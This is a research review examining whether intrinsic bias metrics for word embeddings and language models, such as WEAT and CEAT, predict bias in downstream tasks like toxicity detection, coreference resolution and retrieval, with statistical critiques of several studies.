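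The words came from Jigsaw, yet the correlations with Jigsaw rose the least, by about 0.15 each. This suggests that measuring the right kind of bias mattered more than taking the words from the same dataset. If so, a word set might be reusable with other datasets. However, the classifier that rates BOLD's texts may have been trained on comments like those in Jigsaw, which would weaken this evidence.

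Another possible explanation is that further training changed the associations that CEAT had measured. Katô and Miyao kept their static vectors fixed while training each system, but Cao and colleagues measured CEAT before training the models on Jigsaw or HateXplain. For BOLD, they used the models without further training. The later studies that *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* summarizes fit this explanation, with weak correlations after further training and stronger ones when researchers only prompt the model.

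In a master's thesis from April 2026, *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models*, Hosseinpour trained seven models to detect toxicity in Jigsaw comments and measured CEAT before and after this training. The thesis also compared the models' false alarms for comments mentioning men and women. After training, the CEAT version of WEAT 6 ranked the models in much the same order as the gap in false alarms did. But WEAT 6 concerns careers and families, which have no obvious connection with toxicity, and a Spearman correlation across seven models must reach about 0.79 to be significant. The thesis compared so many metrics that this match could easily have been luck.

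### What 12 or 19 models can establish

For a correlation r across n models, the usual test calculates

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 12 models, a correlation is significant at the 5 percent level if r is above about 0.58 or below about −0.58 (|t| > 2.23). With 19 models, the threshold for r is about 0.46 in either direction.

By this standard, none of CEAT's nine toxicity correlations was significant with the original words, and two were significant with the toxic words: 0.91 for gender on BOLD and 0.49 for race on HateXplain. The second is barely significant, and one result that close to the threshold wouldn't be surprising by chance among nine tests. The 0.56 for religion on BOLD falls just short of significance. We can learn almost nothing from the rise from −0.12 to 0.04 for gender on Jigsaw, since the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.5.

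Small samples also miss real relationships. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of 12 models would find a significant result only about 40 percent of the time, and a study of 19 models about 60 percent. Reaching 80 percent would take about 29 models. The many insignificant results are therefore weak evidence that matched metrics don't correlate.

The correlation of 0.91 is too strong to be ordinary sampling error, but a single unusual model could have caused it. Variance depends on squared differences, so a model whose groups differ three times as much gets a score nine times as high. If 11 models had variances with a mean and standard deviation of 1 on each metric, and the two metrics were unrelated among them, adding a twelfth model with a variance of 12 on both would produce a correlation of 0.91. Spearman's coefficient would be much less sensitive to such a model, but Cao and colleagues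 used Pearson's. Neither of the two scatterplots they printed as examples uses the toxic words.

The models aren't independent either. Of the 12 used for BOLD, five belong to the GPT-2 family, three to GPT-Neo, and two each to BERT and RoBERTa. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo generate text from left to right, while BERT and RoBERTa fill in blanks and need a different procedure to generate text. If the two types of model differ on both CEAT and BOLD, the metrics could correlate across all 12 models even if they were unrelated within each type. Recalculating the correlation for the eight GPT models alone would be an easy way to check this.

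### Matching the groups and the texts

StereoSet and BOLD cover different racial groups, so Cao and colleagues also recalculated the scores with only the four groups they could find in both. The correlation between StereoSet and BOLD's "regard" metric, which rates how respectfully a text treats a group, rose from −0.08 to 0.19 (p = 0.56). The correlation with the stereotype metric rose from −0.18 to 0.08 (p = 0.80).

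The texts also differ. BOLD's openings come from Wikipedia and are fairly formal, while crowd workers wrote StereoSet's sentences to test stereotypes. When Cao and colleagues had the models continue StereoSet sentences instead, such as "Yemen is far away", the correlation for race went from −0.18 to 0.02 (p = 0.98).

All three changes are in the expected direction, but the new correlations are so close to zero that they give no evidence of a relationship. The two stereotype metrics already shared data, because Cao and colleagues had trained the classifier that rates stereotypes in the models' texts partly on StereoSet. This overlap might be expected to inflate the correlation between them, so a correlation of about zero is even more disappointing.

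BOLD may be part of the problem. Its openings about religion include toxic and stereotyped text, and removing the most extreme ones raised the correlation between CEAT and sentiment from −0.42 to 0.11. The scores also depend on how the models generate text. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete five openings about Islam 100 times each. The share of negative completions rose from 4.6 to 15.6 percent when they raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choices are, from 0.5 to 1. *Why Don’t Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (2024) examines why BOLD and two similar metrics disagree even with each other.

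They concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic metrics don't necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatches. Their results support this, but they made each correction separately. The metrics with toxic words still covered different groups. For religion, CEAT included the Amish and Mormons, while HateXplain had only five groups. For gender, BOLD included transgender people and CEAT didn't, so even the correlation of 0.91 comes from metrics that don't fully match. Nobody seems to have tested metrics whose words, groups and texts all match.

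### Models that nobody debiased

As Katô and Miyao objected, nobody had debiased any of the 19 models, so the models may have differed little in bias. Husse and Spitz's CEAT scores suggest that the range was narrow. The test of racial names with pleasant and unpleasant words gave 0.20 for BERT and 0.25 for GPT-2, and the test of gender with career and family words gave 0.35 for BERT and 0.03 for GPT-2. By contrast, the static embeddings that Katô and Miyao modified had WEAT scores for racial bias from about −2 to 2. A narrow range could explain why many of Cao and colleagues' correlations were weak.

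It can't so easily explain why they rose. Cao and colleagues used the same models and toxicity scores before and after they changed the words, so only the intrinsic metric differed. The toxic words may have spread the models' intrinsic scores further apart, but that would be a benefit of matching.

Because the models weren't modified, the correlations can't come from using the same words to modify and score them, as they could in Katô and Miyao's study. This makes the comparison a cleaner test of whether matched words predict behaviour better than the static embedding comparison was, even though it has far fewer data points and weaker results.

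Researchers could combine the two designs by taking several unrelated language models and training versions of each on text with more or fewer stereotypes. They could then check whether the matched metric predicts behaviour both among versions of the same model and across different models. This would be expensive with large models but feasible with ones the size of BERT. Even without this extra training, a larger sample of models would help, and Desai and colleagues' comparison of 53 models shows that this is now practical.

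### The same words in different sentences

Matching the words determines which vectors WEAT compares in static embeddings, but with a language model, the choice of sentence can change the result as much as the choice of words. Delobelle and colleagues tested this on BERT with gender and occupations. They drew 20 random selections of occupations, each with ten stereotypically male and ten stereotypically female occupations, and scored every selection with 11 sentence templates. If the templates were interchangeable, a selection that looked more biased than another with one template should also look more biased with the rest.

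Bias scores from different templates often didn't agree. When Delobelle and colleagues used BERT's vector for the whole sentence, only 17 of the 55 pairs of templates had a significant positive correlation. The scores from "The ... is a person" and "It is the ..." had a correlation of −0.48, so selections that looked more biased with one template tended to look less biased with the other. Using the occupation word's vector instead raised the number of pairs with a significant positive correlation to 34. The templates that agreed poorly tended to have more content, such as "The ... is an engineer".

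Delobelle and colleagues also compared several intrinsic metrics with three extrinsic ones and found "no tangible evidence" of a relationship. They used each metric's original words and templates, so the comparison doesn't test whether matching the words helps. They also covered only five models, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.88 to be significant. Their strongest correlation between an intrinsic metric and bias in an occupation classifier was 0.80 in absolute value, which would be significant in a larger sample. The study is better evidence about templates than about whether intrinsic bias affects behaviour.

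Husse and Spitz found similar problems when they applied several methods to the same eight tests. Scores from whole-sentence templates and scores from CEAT had a correlation of 0.86 across the tests in ELMo, an early language model, but only 0.02 in BERT. The exact choice of words also affected scores. Guo and Caliskan had shortened "fried chicken", a stereotype in their test for African American women, to "chicken". When Husse and Spitz restored the full phrase and other compounds like it, GPT-2's score went from −0.19 to 0.48, a reversal they attribute to this change.

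Some of the disagreement in the literature came from a programming error. Husse and Spitz found that the original code for one template method retrieved vectors for characters instead of words. After they corrected it, ELMo's score for gender with career and family words rose from −0.38 to 1.38, and results that had looked contradictory became more consistent.

When a word set is extracted from a downstream dataset, it is natural to take the sentences from that dataset too. Cao and colleagues matched the words but kept CEAT's original sentences, so the vector for "kill", one of their toxic words, came from Reddit comments, where people might write about killing time or killing monsters in a video game. In the Jigsaw comments, the word may more often be part of a threat. CEAT can use sentences from any collection of text, so the method would not have to change, though each word would have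 to appear in enough comments. Words for small religious groups might be too rare, and the metric would become even more specific to one dataset. But it would measure the associations the model forms when processing the texts it has to classify.

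## What do studies find when both metrics use the same prompts, images or names?

Recent studies often match the two metrics by using the same material for both, such as sentences, photographs or surnames, instead of extracting a word set from a downstream dataset. Most of them report strong correlations, some above 0.9. But nearly all of these correlations are calculated across occupations, images or topics within a single model, whereas the earlier studies compared whole embeddings or models. There is little newer evidence on whether the metrics correlate across embeddings or models, and it is mixed.

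### Comparing occupations and comparing models

An invented example shows how much the two comparisons can differ. Three models each get an intrinsic and an extrinsic score for each of the occupations "nurse", "baker" and "carpenter". A negative score means that the model treats the occupation as female, and a positive score means male. The average size is the mean of the scores without their signs, so that opposite biases don't cancel out.

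| Model | Intrinsic scores | Extrinsic scores | Average size, intrinsic | Average size, extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30, 0, 30 | −10, 0, 10 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| B | −20, 0, 20 | −15, 0, 15 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| C | −10, 0, 10 | −20, 0, 20 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

The correlation across the three occupations is exactly 1 within each model, but the correlation across the models' average scores is exactly −1, because model A has the strongest associations and the fairest behaviour. Pooling all nine pairs of scores gives a correlation of 0.79, which hides the fact that the intrinsic metric ranks the models backwards.

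The two results differ because a correlation ignores scale. The extrinsic scores are a third of the intrinsic scores in model A, three quarters in model B, and double in model C. These ratios don't affect the correlation within a model, but they determine which model looks worse. A strong correlation across occupations therefore helps to rank models only if the ratio is similar in all of them.

A developer who wants to know which occupations to test first in an existing model needs the correlation across occupations, while one who is choosing between two models or checking whether debiasing has worked needs the correlation across models. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Katô and Miyao all studied the correlation across models, so a strong correlation across occupations doesn't contradict any weak correlation they found.

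### Strong agreement within a model

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure, selection bias, for intrinsic and extrinsic bias. For each of the 40 occupations in WinoBias, selection bias is how much more often a model picks that occupation when the sentence contains a male pronoun than when it contains a female one. If a model picks "carpenter" in 70 percent of the sentences with male pronouns and 30 percent of those with female pronouns, the selection bias is 40 points. A model that ignored gender would score 0.

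They measured this twice on the same sentences. The intrinsic version uses the model's next-word predictions, and the extrinsic version turns each sentence into a multiple-choice question, sometimes after a few worked examples. Neither version changes the model's weights. In all four models they tested, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the Pearson correlation between the two versions was at least 0.94. With Llama 3 8B, it was at least 0.90 with 20 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, even if those examples contradicted the stereotypes.

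Each correlation covers 40 occupations and five runs, but the intrinsic score is the same in every run, so there are only 40 distinct intrinsic values, not 200. That is still plenty to rule out chance for a correlation of 0.94.

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, looked inside the models instead. They gave three open models neutral prompts such as "My friend is a nurse", with six different ways of referring to the person and 14 professions. For the extrinsic score, they had the model continue each prompt ten times and used a larger model to label the person in each continuation as female, male or neutral:

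extrinsic score = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

If 45 of the 60 continuations for "nurse" describe a woman, 3 a man and 12 neither, the score is 0.70. For the intrinsic score, they took the model's internal state at the last word of the same prompt. They estimated a gender direction from pairs such as "woman" and "man", then measured how far the state pointed along it:

intrinsic score = average of h · v over the six versions of the prompt

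Here h is the internal state and v is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. This is similar to WEAT, since it also measures whether "nurse" lies nearer to female or male words, but it uses the model's internal state just before it starts generating text.

Bouchouchi and colleagues computed two Spearman correlations at every layer of the network, one across the professions and one across 16 sports. They give the results only as plots. In Llama 3.1 8B, both correlations are high from the earliest layers on. The correlation for professions is also high when the model writes bedtime stories or short texts for English learners, so the result holds for more than one kind of prompt.

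They contrast this with the weak correlations that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and Cao and colleagues reported, and suggest that the earlier studies' mismatched methods may explain the difference. The mismatches may well explain part of it. But Bouchouchi and colleagues also say they measured both biases within a single model rather than across models, and the invented example shows that this change alone could turn a negative correlation into a perfect one.

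Even within one model, the intrinsic score predicts how occupations rank by bias much better than it predicts the amount of bias. Before prompting, Llama 3 8B picked the right person in 94.4 percent of pro-stereotypical Type 2 sentences and 66.8 percent of anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of 27.7 points. With the multiple-choice prompt, the gap shrank to 6.9 points, but the correlation between the two sets of selection biases was 0.98.

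The wording of the prompt can reverse the correlation. When Sivakumar and colleagues began the prompt with false generalizations, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women, the correlation for Llama 3 8B fell from 0.98 to −0.62. For Llama 3 70B it fell from 0.94 to −0.80, and the average selection bias rose from 9.9 to 29.0 points because the model now leaned strongly against the usual stereotypes. The intrinsic scores did not change. They predict what the model does with an ordinary prompt, but a user can change that behavior by adding one sentence.

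### Weaker results from fewer groups

Sivakumar and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about short texts. They took all the questions that the model answered with a given group, and scored the group by the share of those questions that were negative, such as who was rude. A share of 0.5 means no bias. With a plain multiple-choice prompt, the correlations between these scores and the intrinsic scores varied widely.

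| Category | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.98 |
| Physical appearance | 0.81 |
| Religion | 0.69 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 |
| Nationality | 0.42 |

They suggest that the training data may represent some groups better than others, or that stereotypes about different groups work differently in language. The number of groups is a simpler explanation for some of the variation. Age has only two groups, old and not old. Two points always lie on a straight line, so averaging the five runs would give a correlation of either 1 or −1. The 0.98 correlation for age therefore shows little more than that both versions of the test put the same age group higher and that the runs differed little.

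The lower figures are hard to interpret for the same reason, since repeating the runs doesn't add groups. Sivakumar and colleagues also reported only the categories in which the plain correlation was statistically significant. Any category in which the two versions clearly disagreed or showed no relationship would be missing, so the table probably overstates the agreement on BBQ.

### How much agreement does the method guarantee?

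When two metrics use the same prompts, images or names, some of the correlation between them may come from how researchers compute the scores. This resembles the circularity in Katô and Miyao's experiment, although here nobody modified the models to create it.

In the WinoBias comparison, both versions of selection bias measure how the model resolves a pronoun. The first counts as an intrinsic metric because it uses word probabilities, but it already measures the task. Psychologists would call this correlation retest reliability, the agreement between two sittings of much the same test. The result is good evidence that a prompt doesn't remove a bias the model already shows on the same sentences, which is what Sivakumar and colleagues set out to test. It is weak evidence that a metric like WEAT, which doesn't involve resolving pronouns, would predict the same behaviour.

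The problem is most obvious when the task is to rank items by similarity. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied three models that turn images and sentences into vectors in the same space. A search program can use such a model to match pictures to a text, or texts to a picture, by finding the most similar vectors.

They made 1,000 images of faces for each of six groups, such as Black women and White men, by blending pairs of portraits from a research database. For the texts, they put 20,000 words that people had rated for pleasantness into simple sentences such as "This is the word happy." The intrinsic score of an image is a single-word version of WEAT:

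association = (mean cosine with the 25 most pleasant words − mean cosine with the 25 most unpleasant words) / standard deviation of the 50 cosines

The extrinsic score was the average pleasantness of the words in the 500 retrieved texts that best matched the image. Other experiments retrieved images for texts instead, or measured which group's faces the model retrieved. The average Spearman correlation over 114 analyses was 0.83.

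Both scores are computed from the same similarities between images and words. An image that is generally closer to pleasant words will have a higher association and will also retrieve more pleasant words, so we would expect a positive correlation even before running the experiment. The scores can still differ because the association depends on 50 words at the extremes of pleasantness, whereas the retrieved words can come from anywhere in the list. For example, an image could be slightly closer to the most unpleasant words than to the most pleasant ones and still have mostly pleasant words among its 500 nearest.

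Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the relationship isn't trivial because it varies between groups. When one of the models, BLIP-2, retrieved pictures using phrases for a group, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but only 0.51 for Asian men. They suspect the training data contain too few mentions of Asian men for the model to represent them consistently.

This shows that the correlation doesn't have to be perfect, but most of it could still be built into the method. A built-in correlation with some noise would also vary between groups. For instance, if the model made phrases about Asian men more similar in pleasantness than phrases about other groups, their narrower range would lower the correlation even though the method was the same.

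The 42 baseline analyses, out of 114 in total, are more informative. They test associations unrelated to bias, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. Their correlations average 0.85 or 0.86, depending on the type. The four experiments on bias average between 0.78 and 0.91, or 0.82 overall. Retrieval thus reproduces social associations about as faithfully as others, as we would expect if most of the correlation comes from the shared similarities.

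This effect is real for people who use such a search program, because the program ranks results directly by similarity, with no later step that could weaken a bias in the embedding. A coreference system or a tweet classifier, by contrast, learns from its own training data how to use the vectors, so the retrieval result is a poor guide to those tasks. It does suggest that an intrinsic score is most useful when the application uses the vectors directly.

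In half of the bias experiments behind the average correlation of 0.83, each correlation covers images or phrases from only one group. It measures whether the portraits of Black women that lie closer to unpleasant words also retrieve more unpleasant words, not whether Black women get worse results than White men. The correlation could be 0.8 in every group even if all six groups got equally pleasant words on average.

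The other half come closer to measuring unequal treatment. For a word such as "abusive", they test whether a stronger association with one group's faces goes with a larger share of that group among the 500 faces retrieved. The six groups have equal numbers of images, so a fair share would be about 17 percent.

Bouchouchi and colleagues have better safeguards against a built-in correlation. Their extrinsic score comes from text that the model writes freely, and they repeated the whole procedure with months, languages, diseases and colours, for which they expected no gender stereotypes. The correlations there were near zero, so the method doesn't produce a high one automatically. (There was also much less gender bias in those texts, and hence less to correlate.)

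They then intervened by removing the gender direction from the model's internal state at every layer and every word:

new h = h − (h · v) v

In Llama, removing the direction lowered a polarization score from 0.44 to 0.08. The score is roughly the average distance between each profession's score and the mean of all professions. The drop is stronger evidence than the correlation, because it shows that the model uses the information in that direction when it writes.

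It doesn't quite show that the association between "nurse" and women was responsible. The intervention also applies to the words the model generates, so it may make it harder for the model to express gender at all. If every continuation became neutral, the polarization would fall to zero whatever the model associated with nurses. Removing the direction only at the profession word would separate the two explanations.

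### Stereotypes that all the models share

Intrinsic and extrinsic scores might also correlate so well across occupations within a model because both follow widely known stereotypes, rather than anything particular to that model. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between an embedding's gender associations and US employment statistics. If an intrinsic and an extrinsic score each had a correlation of 0.90 with those statistics, and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would still be 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

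Apart from a few exceptions such as "baker", each occupation leaned toward the same gender in every model that Sivakumar and colleagues tested and with every kind of prompt. These directions matched the labour statistics behind WinoBias. The 14 professions in the study by Bouchouchi and colleagues include some of the most stereotyped, such as "nurse", "secretary", "electrician" and "butcher". Any score that detects gender at all would probably put these in roughly the right order.

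Correlating Llama's intrinsic scores with Falcon's answers, and Falcon's intrinsic scores with Llama's answers, would show how much of the correlation is specific to a model. If these correlations were as high as the ones within each model, the intrinsic scores would add almost nothing to what the labour statistics already show about a model. This test would take minutes with the scores from the WinoBias study, but Sivakumar and colleagues don't report it.

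In both Mistral and Falcon, the intrinsic scores before and after instruction tuning had a correlation of at least 0.98. Bouchouchi and colleagues found that the internal scores of a fine-tuned Llama predicted the original model's behaviour about as well as the original's own internal scores did. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning leaves the associations in place. The result would also fit a stereotype so common that scores from almost any model would predict the behaviour about equally well.

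### What happens across models

Few of these studies report a correlation across models, but some publish enough figures to make the comparison. The table gives the average size of the selection bias in the WinoBias study, before prompting and with a prompt containing three worked examples.

| Model | Intrinsic | With three examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 | 0.86 |
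| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 | 0.51 |

The Pearson correlation across the four models is 0.85, but with only four it would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant. It also depends on Llama 3 70B, which has much less bias than the others on both measures. Among the other three, Llama 3 8B has the most intrinsic bias and the least bias in its answers. The intrinsic score would identify the fairest of the four models correctly but would be no help in ranking the rest. (The figures for prompts without examples can't settle the matter, because the published ones for Mistral are identical to those for Llama 3 8B in every column, presumably through a copying error.)

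*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) proposed an intrinsic metric called BiasLens, which matches intrinsic and extrinsic measurements by concept. To measure whether a model links "food" with positive or negative opinions, BiasLens needs only a vector for each of the three concepts, not restaurant reviews.

To get such a vector, they have GPT-4o write 150 short sentences about the concept and train classifiers to distinguish the model's internal states for these sentences from its states for random web text. They then push the model's state in the classifier's direction, layer by layer, until the classifier is 99.9 percent sure that the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the state as a long list of mostly inactive features, shows which features changed. The concept's vector C is that change, and the bias score is a difference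 of two cosines:

BiasLens = | cos(C_food, C_positive) − cos(C_food, C_negative) |

Gao and colleagues compared this score with four measures of how fairly each model classified reviews as positive or negative. The reviews covered six topics (food, service, price, music, comedy and acting) rather than social groups, but the statistical question is the same. The table uses one of the four measures, the gap in F1 between positive and negative reviews. The averages come from the scores Gao and colleagues published for each topic.

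| Model | Spearman correlation across six topics | Average BiasLens | Average F1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.057 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.94 | 0.411 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.191 | 0.010 |

Within each Gemma model, BiasLens ranks the topics in almost the same order as their gaps. It fails when comparing the two models, because the larger one has seven times the score but the same average gap. One reason may be that the method starts from a short prompt, and Gao and colleagues chose a different prompt for each model. This could change the scale of the scores even if the bias were the same, without changing the ranking within each model.

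Even the correlations across topics are weaker evidence than they appear. With six topics, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the 0.71 for Llama could easily be due to chance. The paper's summary gives a correlation above 0.85 with traditional metrics, but only four of the 12 correlations with the fairness measures are that high. For Llama alone, the correlations range from −0.94 to 1.00, depending on the fairness measure.

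### The same surnames in a guess and a decision

The only one of these studies designed to compare models directly found no reliable correlation. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* used Chilean surnames to test eight models, including recent commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some surnames in Santiago are concentrated in wealthy families, so a surname can suggest a person's class.

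For the association score, each model received only a surname and divided 100 points among universities or types of school of different prestige. The score is how many more high-status points the ten elite surnames received than ten common ones. For the decisions, the models rated 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each applicant appeared once with an elite surname and once with a common one, with all other details unchanged.

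The associations ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Comparing elite surnames with rare surnames that have no elite status gave similar results, so the associations weren't just due to the names being unusual. But the surname had almost no effect on the decisions. In five of the eight models, the difference between elite and common names was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and none of the other three showed a clear advantage for elite names.

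Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.6 to 0.8. The 0.20 also depends on the two GPT models, whose decision effects are much less precise than those of the other models. Without them, the correlation is −0.09.

The study also matched each elite surname with a common one and correlated the scores across all 80 combinations of surname pair and model. The correlation was 0.07 (p = 0.57). If we treat the combinations as independent, the true value is unlikely to exceed about 0.3. But the correlation pools surnames and models, as the 0.79 in the invented example did, so it can't show whether a model favours the surnames it most strongly associates with wealth. Eight separate correlations, each across the ten pairs in one model, would answer that, although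 each would be very imprecise.

The association score is itself an answer to a prompt, so the weak result isn't about internal representations. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) did study internal representations, with a somewhat more positive result. They examined how language models represent the gender of first names and whether this could serve as an internal measure of bias when a model predicts a person's occupation. Names with more feminine representations often raised the probability of jobs in which most workers are women, and names with more masculine ones did the reverse.

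For the surnames, the lack of correlation is mostly due to how little the decisions varied. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but a decision effect of only −0.01 points, so a strong association need not lead to unequal decisions. The results don't show whether association scores would predict the size of the effect among models that do treat the surnames differently, because hardly any of these eight did.

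## Why can well-matched metrics still disagree?

Matching the words ensures that both metrics concern the same association, but the system may not rely on that association. The language models that linked Chilean surnames with elite universities, for example, gave applicants almost the same ratings whatever their surname. Whether an association leads to a performance gap depends on the task, on which errors researchers count and on what the system learned from its own training data.

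### A hateful word doesn't make a tweet hateful

Katô and Miyao offer a hypothesis for why their matched scores predicted bias in coreference resolution but not in hate speech detection. In WinoBias, the words on the WEAT lists are also the words a system chooses between. A hate speech classifier judges whole tweets, and a tweet such as "I hate Mondays" can contain a word from their hateful list without being hate speech.

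How each system turns scores into decisions may also matter. Suppose a coreference system gives "physician" a score of 0.51 and "secretary" a score of 0.49. Adding 0.03 to the second score changes the answer. A hate speech classifier compares a single score with a fixed threshold. If a biased embedding raises a harmless tweet's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and the threshold is 0.50, the classifier still labels the tweet harmless and the performance gap stays the same. Only tweets near the threshold can change labels, whereas WinoBias consists largely of sentences that are hard to decide.

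One way to test their hypothesis would be to calculate the performance gap separately for tweets that contain a listed word and tweets that don't. If the hypothesis is right, WEAT should correlate more strongly with the gap among tweets that contain one. The test would need only the classifiers' existing predictions.

### Errors that cancel out

Some performance measures may hardly change even when an association affects a system's decisions. Suppose a test set has 100 white-sounding and 100 African-American-sounding tweets, with 50 hateful tweets in each group. A classifier flags 40 of the hateful tweets and 10 of the harmless ones in each group, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80 for both groups.

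Now suppose the embedding associates African-American-sounding words more strongly with hatefulness and white-sounding words less strongly. The classifier flags more tweets in one group and fewer in the other.

| | White-sounding | African-American-sounding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets flagged | 36 | 44 | |
| Harmless tweets flagged | 6 | 14 | |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.76 | +0.10 |
| Recall | 0.72 | 0.88 | −0.16 |
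| F1 | 0.78 | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The classifier now flags 28 percent of the harmless African-American-sounding tweets but only 12 percent of the harmless white-sounding ones. A team that checked only accuracy would see no difference between the groups, and a team that checked only F1 would see a small difference that seems to favour African-American-sounding tweets.

The gaps in precision and recall have the signs that Katô and Miyao expected. The correlations they observed also tend in the expected direction, but they are weak. Cancellation can explain the weak correlations only for F1, because precision and recall each measure just one side of the trade-off.

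Nothing similar happens in coreference resolution. If a system always links the pronoun to one of the two occupations, each mistake adds a wrong link and misses the correct one. If its correct answers on 100 anti-stereotypical sentences drop from 70 to 60, its precision, recall and F1 each fall by ten points. That would explain why WEAT's correlations with the three gaps on WinoBias were almost identical.

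### Bias that a classifier leaves unused

Further training can make well-matched metrics disagree, especially for language models. Developers usually adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means adding a small classification layer and training both the model and the layer on the task. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies and to resolve coreference. They debiased the training data in several ways, then measured how this changed the model's behaviour and its representations.

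Their intrinsic metric, compression, measures how easily a simple classifier, called a probe, can recover gender. It is based on the number of bits needed to send the genders of n people to a recipient who already has the model's representations of their biographies. Without a probe, each gender takes one bit. After the first n1 genders, the probe can learn from those already sent, and each later gender takes −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the right answer. At p = 0.9, each gender takes about 0.15 bits.

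compression = n / (n1 + sum of −log2 p over the remaining genders)

The probes used the same biographies and WinoBias sentences as the extrinsic metrics. For coreference, the probe predicted the stereotypical gender of an occupation instead of a person's gender.

Fine-tuning lowered compression from 10.12 to 4.12 for occupation prediction but raised it from 0.96 to 1.98 for coreference. An intrinsic score measured before fine-tuning can therefore be a poor description of the model that people use.

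Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov tested whether debiasing had affected the representations by freezing each fine-tuned language model and training a new classification layer on the original, biased data. In the table, bias is the correlation between an occupation's recall gap and its percentage of women, so a high value means the classifier's errors follow the stereotype.

| Training data for occupation prediction | Compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
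|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers of men and women, by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Equal numbers, by dropping biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping biographies seemed to be by far the best method, but most of the bias came back with the new classification layer. The language model still contained the gender information, and the old layer had used it less. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov confirmed that this was possible by training only a classification layer on the reduced data, leaving RoBERTa unchanged. The bias was just 0.15, although the representations couldn't have improved.

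The two metrics can disagree because the intrinsic one measures what information is available and the extrinsic one measures how the system uses it. For occupation prediction, compression accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in the total recall gap before retraining but 45 percent afterwards. The share also rose for most other measures of bias, but for false positives it fell from 35 to 5 percent.

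In coreference resolution, compression accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the F1 gap before retraining and 71 percent after (correlations of about 0.91 and 0.84). These correlations rest largely on the contrast between training data with and without gender-swapped copies of the documents. The two kinds of training data with the copies gave F1 gaps of about 2.4 points and a compression of about 1.5, while the two without them gave gaps of about 7 points and a compression of about 2.0. Running each condition with ten random seeds adds points to the plot but no new kinds of training data.

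Bias can also seem to disappear from the representations when it hasn't. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) applied three debiasing methods to BERT and ALBERT before fine-tuning. On BERT, one method greatly improved a WEAT-like score but worsened a score based on word probabilities, and another did the reverse. After debiasing ALBERT, a simple classifier could still tell which gender people associate with words such as "nurse" almost as accurately as before, but with less confidence. No method consistently narrowed the gaps in text classification on its own. Removing or swapping gendered words in the task's training data helped more.

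Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, report the opposite mismatch. Some debiasing methods made a model's outputs less biased but increased the gender information in its internal representations. Such measurements also depend on the layer examined. In the models tested in this paper, gender was easiest to recover from the last layer.

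### Stereotypes in the task data

A system can learn a stereotype from its fine-tuning data even if the original model didn't have it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, using intrinsic and extrinsic metrics with the same words. For 28 occupations, their intrinsic metric compared how strongly RoBERTa associated the occupation with "she" and with "he". Their extrinsic metric compared the fine-tuned classifier's recall for biographies that originally used "she" and for those that originally used "he". For toxic comment detection, both metrics covered the same 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

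The two scores correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. But these correlations could have arisen because the same stereotypes appear in RoBERTa's training text and in the task data. When Steed and colleagues controlled for the share of women's biographies in each occupation, the intrinsic score explained very little. A change in the intrinsic score as large as the one debiasing produced for nurses went with a change of only 0.5 percent in the ratio of women's to men's recall, while a 10 percent increase in the share of women's biographies went with a 6.5 percent rise in that ratio.

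They also replaced RoBERTa's weights with random numbers before fine-tuning, which removed everything it had learned from general text. The new classifier was less accurate (80.4 instead of 86.3 percent), but its biases for the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with the original classifier's, so the biographies alone had taught it much the same pattern.

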